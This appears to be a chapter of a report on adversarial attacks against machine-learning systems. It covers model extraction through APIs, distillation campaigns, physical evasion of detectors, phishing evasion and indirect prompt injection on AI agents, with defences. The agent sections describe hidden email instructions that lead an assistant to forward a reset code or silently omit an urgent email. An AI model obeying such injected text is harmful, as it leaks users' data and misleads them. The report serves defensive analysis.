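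Attackers can also use some queries to train the surrogate to imitate the target, by sending ordinary inputs and recording the answers. *Adversarial Attacks on Transformers-Based Malware Detectors* (2022) describes an early example, in which Hu and Tan (2017) trained one network to imitate a malware detector and a second to produce malicious inputs that would get past it. Attackers can spread such queries over months, and each looks like normal use because no input has been altered yet.

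The security company Kaspersky tested a surrogate attack on a malware detector. When a detector is installed on the user's computer, attackers can extract it by reverse-engineering the program, as researchers at Skylight reported for the antivirus product Cylance. Many detectors are too large to install, so companies run them in the cloud. The user's machine then typically computes features, a numerical summary of each file, and uploads only those, because legal restrictions and limited bandwidth make it hard to send whole files. An attacker lacks the detector's weights but has the code that computes the features, and can get a verdict on any file by scanning it.

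Kaspersky's researchers built a network similar to the one in their product and trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malware. At a threshold where it would flag one harmless file in 100,000, it caught about 60% of the malware in their test collection. Their attack only added new sections to a malicious file, so that in most cases the program would still run. With full access to the network, the attack got about 89% of malicious files past it. Adding text strings was enough for 80% of them. The strings that helped included "MessageBoxA", which is common in harmless software.

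The researchers then repeated the attack without the weights. They trained surrogates with different numbers and sizes of layers on files from outside the original training set, labelled with either the original network's verdicts or those of the full antivirus product. Attacks prepared on the surrogates worked about as well against the original network as attacks with full access, and sometimes better, though they took more steps. Keeping the weights on a server gave this network very little protection, because the code for the features was on every customer's machine.

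The attack altered the features directly, and the researchers simplified how they handled strings in a way that a real file wouldn't allow, although they report that this made almost no difference. A file that fools the network may still be caught by the product, which also uses other models, detection rules and human analysts. Two changes to the network's training failed to stop the attack. A third defence ran the network several times with random units switched off and looked for unstable scores. It caught half of the adversarial files but also flagged about 10% of unaltered ones. Kaspersky also describes monotonic networks, in which any addition to a file can only make it look more suspicious. This design blocks the attack, so an attacker would have to remove or rewrite parts of the program, which is harder to do without breaking it.

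### Recovering one layer of a language model

Attackers can extract parts of a model by querying it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of commercial language models through their public APIs.

A language model turns a prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, called the hidden state $g(p)$. Its last layer multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to get one score, or logit, for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

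$$z = W g(p)$$

The hidden state's length, $h$, is much smaller than the vocabulary size, $l$. In the open LLaMA models, $h$ is between 4,096 and 8,192, and $l$ is 32,000. For any prompt, the list of $l$ scores is therefore a combination of the same $h$ columns of the output matrix.

Suppose $h$ is 2 and the vocabulary has five tokens. Two prompts produce the scores $(1, 0, 2, 1, 3)$ and $(0, 1, 1, -1, 2)$, and a third produces $(2, 3, 7, -1, 12)$. The third list is twice the first plus three times the second, and every later list will also be a combination of the first two. An outsider who sees only the scores can conclude that the hidden state has two numbers, because the rank of the table of outputs equals the hidden dimension.

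On a real model, rounding errors obscure the pattern, so Carlini and colleagues computed singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for the point where they drop sharply. For Pythia-1.4B, whose hidden dimension is 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The result was within one of the nominal dimension for five of the six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal dimension of 768. The attack found 757 because the model effectively uses only that many dimensions. The same calculation gives the matrix $W$, up to an unknown $h \times h$ matrix that mixes its columns.

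Commercial APIs didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could add a large bias $B$ to an unlikely token $i$, which pushed it into the top five, and compare its log-probability $y_i$ with that of a reference token $R$:

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

The attacker could measure four tokens against the reference at a time, so each score took a quarter of a query. If the API returned no probabilities but still allowed a bias, the best attack needed 3.7 queries per score, because the attacker had to find the bias at which the model output each token. Hiding the probabilities thus made the attack take about 15 times as many queries but did not prevent it.

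With OpenAI's permission, the researchers found the hidden dimensions of five of its models. Extracting the whole last layer cost $4 for ada (dimension 1,024) and $12 for babbage (2,048). For one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding the dimension cost $200. The researchers estimated that extracting the full layer would cost about $2,000, but they did not do it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains a refinement that uses the model's final normalisation step. This step puts the hidden states on a sphere, so the scores lie on a stretched sphere. Fitting that shape recovers $W$ except for an unknown rotation or reflection.

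OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues notified them, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers suggest, among other measures, refusing requests that use both the bias and the log-probabilities. They see no immediate practical harm from losing this one layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer beneath. The finding matters more for how providers think about access, because two convenience settings let customers learn about weights that the providers meant to keep secret.

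### Copying behaviour through many accounts

A competitor can copy much of a model's behaviour without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, which is known as distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models, but most large providers forbid competitors to distil them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a per-account limit might easily allow. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

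The reports from later in 2026 describe both heavier and lighter use per account. According to the Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic*, Anthropic counted more than 151 million interactions from over 3,500 accounts between May and July, or about 43,000 per account. In OpenAI's case, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users in two days, an average of at most four per user, which is too few for any practical rate limit to stop.

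The people behind those requests wanted the intermediate reasoning of OpenAI's models, which the company hides from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that they manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. For instance, they copied an encrypted block of reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it. OpenAI links the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but it isn't sure that all the users belonged to one group, and the attempts did not necessarily succeed.

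These figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject, and outsiders can't check most of them. In July, Moonshot denied building its model Kimi K3 by distillation, and the Chinese government rejects the accusations in general. But US agencies make similar claims. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes copying operations that spread requests over several providers, cloud platforms and resellers, and switch routes automatically when one is blocked.

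Some copying doesn't require an account with the provider. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies buy logs of legitimate customers' conversations. Rate limits and account bans don't affect a buyer who never sends a query. In Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, concedes that copying is very hard to stop completely but thinks slowing it is worth the effort.

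A copied model may also help with evasion. An attacker with full access to a copy trained to answer like the original could use it as a surrogate for developing attacks. How well those attacks transfer to the original would need testing, since a copy can imitate the original's answers and still fail on different inputs.

### Recognising suspicious queries

In a query attack, an attacker estimating a gradient sends thousands of nearly identical images, which ordinary customers rarely do. A provider can keep a compact fingerprint of each recent input and flag an account that sends too many close matches. This can work well against a simple attack from a single account.

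Detecting attacks by looking for similar queries works less well when the attacker knows about it. The attacker can spread queries over many accounts so that each one sends only a few similar inputs. The provider then has to compare inputs across all its customers, which requires keeping records of everyone's queries. Carlini and colleagues consider those records a significant privacy risk. An attacker can also vary the inputs enough that their fingerprints no longer match. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers can often defeat published detectors of this kind.

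Honest use can look suspicious too. A security camera sends long runs of almost identical frames, and a photographer may upload twenty versions of one portrait. If a service gets 10 million honest queries a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, its staff must handle 1,000 false alarms a day. A looser threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

Distillation leaves other traces, which may only be visible across many prompts because each one can look harmless alone. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive prompts about a narrow set of skills, and for accounts that coordinate their activity or share payment methods. The US agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to share their findings with one another. These methods are suited to detecting attackers who need millions of answers. They are much less effective against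 someone who needs a few hundred queries to fool a classifier, and useless against an adversarial example prepared entirely on a surrogate model.

### Four ways to supply a model

The same weights can be on a company's server, in a phone or on a public download page, and the owner's options differ in each case.

| Supplied as | What an attacker can get | What the owner can observe | How the owner repairs it |
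|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Answers to queries | Every query and the account that sent it | One change on the server reaches everyone |
| Model on a device | The weights, with some effort, and unlimited local queries | Often nothing | Each user has to install an update |
| Open weights | The weights | Nothing after the download | A new version, while old copies remain in use |
| Fine-tuning service | Influence over a customer's model through its training files | The uploaded files and the resulting model | Retrain or withdraw that customer's model |

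The main advantage of a cloud service is that its owner can investigate and repair problems centrally. After outside researchers showed that they could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, the companies acknowledged the report and the same attacks stopped working. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Both the model and the safeguards changed, and OpenAI ran the test itself, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed or how well an unfamiliar attack would do.

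A cloud model's customers also all depend on the same model. An attacker can develop an adversarial image using a cheap account, then use it against a bank that sends its identity checks to that model. The provider may see the attacker's test queries but has no reason to connect them with the bank. Some providers also offer their models through partners' platforms, where the protections may differ. OpenAI has said it still needs to bring partner-hosted versions up to the standard of those it hosts itself.

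Anyone who owns a device can study the model on it for as long as they like. Encrypting the weights makes them harder to extract, but the owner can still query the model as often as the hardware allows, and there is no account to ban. Fixes spread more slowly because some users postpone updates and some devices never get them. But an attack on one phone doesn't give the attacker access to anyone else's, and users' photographs can stay on their phones. If the model only sorts those photographs, that privacy may well be worth more than protecting the weights.

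A developer who publishes weights can't recall them. If someone finds a weakness, the developer can release a better version, but every downloaded copy keeps the weakness, and so may many models built from those copies. Publication also lets outsiders test the model with the strongest attacks, which is how RobustBench exposed several weak defences. A buyer of a closed model usually has to rely on the vendor's test or on weaker tests through the API.

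If customers can fine-tune a model, anyone who can slip examples into a customer's training file could poison it. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, fewer than a hundred examples were enough. Fine-tuning an open model can also make evasion easier, because an attacker who knows which public model the company started from has a ready-made surrogate, and fine-tuning may leave many of that model's brittle features unchanged.

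### What access do outsiders have in practice?

Research papers usually choose a form of access and study its consequences, but Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners which forms they allow. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked directly with AI models or their data answered an anonymous questionnaire, 201 of them in full. The researchers recruited them through social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts. Just over half had models in production, 34% worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and 28.4% at companies with more than 1,000.

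The 43 questions covered the participants' background, one of their AI projects and their views on security. For the project, participants said whether third parties could access the training data, the weights, the test inputs and the outputs, and how many queries they could make over the model's lifetime.

The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of participants, let outsiders query the model and see its outputs but not access its weights or training data. Another 25.1% reported no outside access to any of these, and 7.4% reported systems that accepted inputs without showing the outputs, which leaves an attacker with little except attacks transferred from another model. Only 4.1% described a system that gave third parties access to both its weights and its inputs, as a full-access attack requires. For attacks that don't need the weights, the share was 34.6%.

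The answers about queries differed sharply from what researchers assume.

| Queries a third party can make | Participants | Evasion papers | Model-copying papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% | – | – |

The columns for papers give the number of queries that published attacks need. Among participants, 19.1% did not answer. Most evasion attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few owners set their limit in that range, and they tend to allow almost no queries or set no limit. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker and should study attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

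The existing attacks are still relevant, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the owner allows a million. The rows for at least 1,000 queries add up to about 24% of participants. An attack that needed fewer than 100 queries could apply to between 28.8% and 44.4% of the systems, depending on how many queries the owners in the second row allow.

The number of queries an attack needs also depends on the size of the inputs. The survey found that 27.2% of participants worked with 10 to 100 features per input and another 25.8% with 100 to 1,000. On a model with 100 numerical features, even the crude finite-difference method takes only 200 queries per gradient. But small changes add up across fewer features in such a model, so the attacker may have to make larger and more obvious ones.

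Research assumptions about poisoning were further from practice. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacks altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. Only 6.6% of participants said that third parties could access their training data directly, while 71.6% said that third parties could not. But at least 42% of those with closed training data had taken some of it from public sources, where an outsider might have altered it before collection. Models trained by others give attackers another route, and 48.1% of all participants fine-tuned such a model.

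The sample leans towards Europe and North America. Participants reported on their own systems, so the survey covers only the access they knew about and would miss a leaked API key or an overlooked debugging page. The figures also predate most of the large language-model services described above, and the researchers excluded people who only used tools such as ChatGPT. Participants with more knowledge of security, or of AI security in particular, did not report significantly tighter access to weights, data or queries. Grosse and colleagues think the business model, the application or the industry may explain the differences better.

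## How the intended use determines the harm

The same printed T-shirt could hide its wearer from the person detector in a photo app, a security camera or a car, but the harm depends heavily on the product.

### One T-shirt in three products

A person detector draws a box around each person in a picture. Researchers had already hidden people from such detectors behind a patterned sheet of cardboard, but the pattern worked badly on clothing, which wrinkles as the wearer moves. To measure the wrinkling, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed people walking in it and tracked how the corners of the squares moved. They then designed a pattern that kept the detector's confidence low under these distortions and under changes in lighting, colour and angle.

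In videos of people walking indoors and outdoors, the shirt hid its wearer from the detector YOLOv2 in 57% of frames and from another detector, Faster R-CNN, in 47%. The earlier pattern, printed on a shirt, hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 18%. The new shirt worked well up to four metres from the camera and at angles of up to 20 degrees. It worked much less well at 30 degrees, and beyond seven metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. In digital tests, a shirt designed against one detector hid the wearer from the other only 10% to 13% of the time.

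In a photo app, the detector decides which pictures appear when the owner searches for people. A stranger in the background might be glad if the detector missed them, but nobody makes money from a missed detection. The owner can still find the picture by scrolling, so there is little reason to fix these errors.

In a building, the detector's output decides whether an alarm sounds or a guard looks at the screen, so a burglar gains if it fails. If the alarm sounds at the first detection, the shirt has to work in every frame, so the burglar's chance of success is below 57%. Over ten independent frames it would be $0.57^{10}$, or about 0.4%, but neighbouring frames look alike, so the real chance is higher. An owner who is tired of false alarms might instead set the alarm to sound only when the detector finds a person in most frames of a ten-second window, and then the shirt could easily work.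 Extra cameras at other angles would help against this shirt, but Hu, Huang and colleagues made shirts, skirts and dresses that hide people from several angles (*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, 2022).

The building's owner can address the weakness without changing the model. A factory can require plain uniforms so that a guard notices a patterned T-shirt, but a shopping centre can't. An infrared camera that responds to body heat probably wouldn't pick up a pattern printed in ordinary ink, though an attacker could look for another way to fool it. At night, when the building should be empty, a motion sensor may be enough, because it doesn't matter whether the moving thing looks like a person.

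In a car, the detector may control the brakes, so a failure could kill the person wearing the shirt. The most likely victim may be someone who bought the shirt to avoid surveillance and then crossed a road. The shirt works only within seven metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in half a second, so the car has to start braking before the pedestrian is close enough for the shirt to affect detection. At 10 km/h in a car park, the car takes 2.5 seconds to cover that distance, and the shirt could make more of a difference. But this limit comes from phone video shrunk to 416 by 416 pixels, and it could be quite different for a sharper camera or a larger pattern.

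Carmakers can add a second sensor, such as radar, but its value depends on how the car combines the two. Suppose the camera misses the wearer 57% of the time and the radar misses 1% of the time, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, it fails to brake 0.57% of the time. If it brakes only when both detect something, perhaps to avoid stopping for plastic bags, it fails 57.4% of the time, which is slightly worse for the wearer than using the camera alone.

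### Stickers on roads and traffic signs

CERT/CC's note includes a March 2019 demonstration in which Tencent's Keen Security Lab put stickers on the road surface of a closed course and made Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, change lanes. In January 2020, researchers demonstrated similar attacks with projected images, for instance from a drone. These images leave nothing on the road for an investigator to find.

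The demonstration used a whole car, and the wrong output reached the steering. The remaining safeguard was a driver who had to notice the drift and steer back in time. The test took place on a closed course with no ordinary traffic, under conditions the attackers controlled. It showed that the attack was possible, but it did not measure how often the attack would work on a public road or how often drivers would fail to correct it.

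Researchers have tested attacks on traffic signs more broadly. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on cars in general. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands in the US. One recognised only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs, and one both. The team didn't have the weights of the cars' recognition models, so they designed stickers using two public detectors as surrogates and three published methods for hiding a sign. They tested each of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and surrogate three times.

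Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both against the stop-sign recognition of the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the methods' inventors transferred their attacks to other models. The published rates were also a poor guide to which method would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

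One reason may be that most of these cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants it to see a fake sign needs to succeed only once. If $p_i$ is the chance of success at moment $i$ and the moments are independent,

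$$P(\text{hidden}) = \prod_i p_i, \qquad P(\text{fake sign accepted}) = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$$

Remembering signs it has already detected protects a system against attacks that hide signs, but makes fake signs more dangerous. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding a sign at each moment has a 35% chance of hiding it for ten moments in a row. A fake sign with a 10% chance of being detected at each moment has a 65% chance of being detected at least once in ten.

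Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled did remember them. Attacks may also work better on real streets than at the test site, a rooftop car park with a 5 mph speed limit. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed but 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so it has less time to detect a sign on a street. These results for signs may not hold for lane markings.

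When a car fails to recognize a road sign, the harm depends on whether a person or the car is driving. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have. A driver who loses this reminder can still look at the road. In a driverless taxi, nobody may be watching, and the same failure could cause the car to drive through a junction without stopping.

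### Filters for malware, spam and phishing

People try to fool spam filters every day, while few drivers will ever encounter an adversarial stop sign. CERT/CC singles out machine-learning tools for cybersecurity because their intended use exposes them to adversarial input. Attackers of these tools have a steady financial motive and can try again with little effort. They often get some feedback too, since a spammer can open an account with the mail service and see which messages arrive.

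These attackers can make large changes, but, as in Kaspersky's test, the altered file still has to run, because broken malware is useless to them. If $s(x)$ is the filter's suspicion score for a file $x$, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{x'} \; s(x') \quad \text{such that } x' \text{ still does what } x \text{ does}$$

A phishing page imitates a real site to steal passwords, so a page altered to evade a detector must still deceive people. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 470 people. Half of them judged legitimate pages and ordinary phishing pages, and the other half judged legitimate pages and phishing pages that had evaded a detector. Three of the four alterations the researchers made, such as adding a background image, left the pages about as convincing as ordinary phishing. People noticed the fourth, added typing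 errors, more often. All the participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than people reading their email.

Attackers can evade phishing detectors without changing how a page looks. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors while keeping each page's appearance in a browser the same. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners sent the fewest queries, 320, but it took two people 42 days. A third-placed contestant working alone sent 608 and finished in 12 days. Skilled labour can cost an attacker more than queries do. Changes that take little effort have smaller effects. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) found that realistic changes of this kind worsened phishing detectors' performance by 3% to 10%, and that some detectors were unaffected by the most realistic attacks.

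*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes in more detail the 100 evasive phishing pages that the NIST taxonomy mentions. The researchers found them among 9,174 inputs that the commercial detector had passed to human analysts in July 2022, out of hundreds of thousands it analysed that month. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name in 25 pages, blurred the logo in 23, cropped the logo in 20 and left out the company's name in 16. Some pages used several of these tactics. Phishers have used similar tricks for decades to stop software reading the text in an image.

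This is good evidence that simple tricks are common and partly work, but weaker evidence that attackers never use gradients, because the sample contains only pages that made the detector uncertain. A highly successful gradient attack might have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no analyst would have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they can't be certain how the attackers made any page. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients against network intrusion detectors, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese for this claim.

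The economic argument seems stronger to me than the count of pages. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious common mark, not optimising an adversarial example. Since plenty of simpler attacks already get through, he sees little reason to prioritise adversarial examples.

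An attacker may also lose some victims by evading the filter. Yuan and colleagues included real pages from the same set of 100 in their study, and people found these easier to recognise than ordinary phishing. A page with a blurred logo may reach more inboxes but fool a smaller share of the people who open it.

The classifier is also rarely the only defence. Facebook checks a post for signs of automation, then for a fake or stolen account, then for behaviour typical of spammers, and only then for forbidden content. A spammer has to get past all four layers and usually can't tell which one blocked the post. So even someone with a perfect adversarial image needs a believable account that behaves normally.

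### Language models that can act

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to send email, run commands or click on web pages. Indirect prompt injection is dangerous for agents because the user's request and the text of a stranger's email enter the model as one stream of tokens. The model has to work out which parts are instructions to follow, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

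Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and one message contains hidden text telling it to find the latest password-reset code and forward it to an outside address. The theft can succeed only if the assistant reads content that a stranger can write, has access to the code, and can send it out. An operator can prevent this theft by removing any one of these conditions, however easy the model is to fool.

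| Reads private data | Reads strangers' content | Can send or change things | What an injection can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Falsify a summary of a web page |
| Yes | Yes | No | Falsify an answer about the user's own files |
| No | Yes | Yes | Post spam or place an order, but not leak secrets |
| Yes | No | Yes | Nothing, because the attacker can't reach the model |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Steal data, or delete and alter it |

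It's easy to put a product in the wrong row. A browsing agent that can't send email may still be able to open any web address, and an attacker can tell it to open one containing the stolen code. The attacker's server then records the code. Files that seem private can also contain strangers' text, such as an applicant's CV. And a false answer can be harmful if the user acts on it, for example by paying an invoice into the wrong account.

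### Success rates in browsers, code and computer use

Published success rates for these attacks range from zero to 100%, partly because the tests allow attackers different numbers of attempts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools such as shop or banking software, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. The attacker controlled one piece of content and had to make the agent take a specific harmful action, usually without the agent's final answer hinting at it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

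Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas real attackers usually know less. But the rates also count unsubmitted drafts as failures. Participants submitted only 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts for judging, and 8,648 of those succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

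*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested how much repeated attempts help an attacker, using seven browser agents and 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the injection and try up to 64 times, the success rate rose to 30.66% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65.23% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 78.81% to 95.41% for the other five.

These results are closer to the competition's than they look. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 27%. If each has an 8.5% chance, it is over 99%. The models and tasks differ, so the match may be partly coincidence, but a low success rate per attempt clearly offers little protection if an attacker can keep sending emails.

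*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested hand-written attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 140 attacks on multi-step browser tasks succeeded, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. On a coding benchmark, up to 100% of attacks on the same models succeeded. There, the attacker planted instructions in a "skill", a file that teaches an agent how to do a kind of task. Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly for the browser, where attacks get the most attention. Another possible reason is that an agent is supposed to follow instructions in a skill but not instructions in a web page.

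| Product surface | Test | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Saban | Fixed, hand-written | 0 of 140 |
| Browser | *BrowseSafe++* | Fixed, original injection | 0.49–4.00% of tasks |
| Browser | *BrowseSafe++* | Revised, up to 64 attempts | 30.66–95.41% of tasks |
| Coding | Saban | Hand-written skill files | Up to 100% |
| Tools, coding and computer use combined | Dziemian and colleagues | Human attackers, per attempt | 0.5–8.5% |

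The success rate of an attack also depends on what the attacker wants to change. *BrowseSafe++* found that attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of tasks when they only had to change the agent's answer, but on 7.90% when they had to change something in the application. The rates were 81.43% and 28.52% for GPT-5.5, and 96.86% and 83.51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which protected the application much less. For a company choosing a model to compare hotel prices, the first rate in each pair is the relevant one, but both are relevant if the agent can also book rooms.

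### Limiting what an agent may do

The simplest way to reduce the harm is to withhold permissions that the task doesn't need. An assistant that summarises mail doesn't need to send any, and one that answers letters can save drafts for the user to send. An agent that pays bills could be limited to suppliers already on a list. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so an injected instruction can't override them however it is worded, although a programming mistake might leave a gap. By contrast, Dziemian and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers have easily bypassed defences originally reported to have a 0% attack success rate.

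A more elaborate design keeps trusted instructions apart from untrusted data. Suppose the user says, "Send Anna the meeting time from the latest email." One model sees only this request and writes a plan to open the latest email, extract a time and send it to Anna's address in the contact list. A second model reads the email but has no tools and can return only a time. Ordinary code then carries out the plan. If the email contains an order to forward the whole mailbox, the second model can't carry it out, even if it tries. The attacker can still make it return the wrong time, so the worst result is a missed meeting.

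This design can't handle every task. If the user says, "Do whatever my landlord asks in this email," the plan depends on the untrusted text, and the system has to refuse, ask the user or give up the protection. Suppose an assistant does 1,000 tasks a month, the design blocks 80 of them, and each blocked task costs the user £3 in time. The design then costs £240 a month. If an injection has a 1% chance each month of causing a £50,000 loss, the expected harm is £500, and the design pays for itself if it prevents about half of that. If the most the user could lose is £1,000, the expected harm is £10 and the design isn't worth having. (All these numbers are invented.)

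### When a person has to approve

Operators often rely on a person to catch what the model misses, but this works badly if the person sees only the agent's final answer. In one scenario from the competition, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message contained instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user got a pleasant, believable summary with no sign that the email was missing.

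The full record of the agent's actions would have shown the change, but Dziemian and colleagues think such records, like the models' written reasoning, are too long and complex for people to check effectively. The harmful actions in the competition were also related to the agent's task. Marking an email as read is normal for a mail assistant, and a coding agent that plants a backdoor while fixing a bug is still editing the files it was asked to edit.

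An agent that asks for approval before every action might ask 40 times a day. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user will see one about every 250 days, and by then most people will be clicking "yes" without reading. Asking only about actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as paying a new recipient or deleting a folder, makes the user more likely to pay attention. The request also has to show the action itself, because the agent's description of it may have come from the attacker. For a payment, this means showing the account number and amount that the software is about to send to the bank.

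## How severity scores and laws take context into account

People who publish severity scores or write laws have to cover thousands of systems they will never see, so they need a standard way to account for deployment context. An operator who removes an agent's permission, by contrast, is adjusting one system and knows what it does.

### How CVSS works

Security teams usually rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. In version 3.1, the scorer begins with eight base metrics. Four describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker has to be (attack vector), whether the attack depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control (attack complexity), what account privileges the attacker needs (privileges required), and whether someone else has to do something,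 such as open a file (user interaction). A fifth, scope, records whether the attacker can use the flaw to harm components beyond the flawed one. The last three rate the damage to the secrecy of data (confidentiality), the correctness of data (integrity), and the system's ability to keep working (availability).

The CVSS base score assumes a reasonable worst case. Owners can adjust it for their deployment context with environmental metrics, which let them replace any of the eight answers with the one that is true at their site, and raise or lower the importance of confidentiality, integrity and availability there. Public databases generally list only the base score, so each owner has to make the adjustment alone. Spring and colleagues note that many organisations give the base score a lot of weight when they set priorities, although it isn't meant to be used for that on its own.

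FIRST's specification gives each answer a numerical weight. For the first four metrics, it multiplies the weights:

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

It combines the three kinds of damage into one number, $D = 1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)$, and then calculates

$$\text{Impact} = \begin{cases} 6.42\,D & \text{if scope is unchanged} \\ 7.52\,(D-0.029) - 3.25\,(D-0.02)^{15} & \text{if scope is changed} \end{cases}$$

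The base score is the sum of the two results, multiplied by 1.08 if scope is changed, capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth. A flaw that does no damage scores 0.

Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, so it is close to zero when an attack is almost impossible. CVSS instead adds its scores for exploitability and impact. As a result, an attack that requires physical access, administrator rights, a user's help and considerable luck still scores 6.0 out of 10 if it would fully compromise the system. This is defensible for a measure of severity, but it makes the score a poor estimate of risk.

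### A maximum score for gradient descent

Spring and colleagues scored VU#425163, the CERT/CC note on gradient descent, by considering plausible bad cases. An attacker could force a wrong label over a network, automate the attack, and submit inputs without logging in or involving a user. They set scope to "changed" because a wrong label can change the behaviour of the car or robot around the model. They rated the impact on integrity as high because the attack makes the output wrong, the impact on availability as high because an attack that makes a Tesla change lanes could cause a crash, and the impact on confidentiality as "none".

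The table lists their answers next to this report's own answers for an offline tool that sorts photographs, with FIRST's weights.

| Metric | VU#425163 | Weight | Offline photo tool | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 | Local | 0.55 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 | High | 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 | Low | 0.62 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 | None | 0.85 |
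| Scope | Changed | – | Unchanged | – |
| Confidentiality | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Integrity | High | 0.56 | Low | 0.22 |
| Availability | High | 0.56 | None | 0 |
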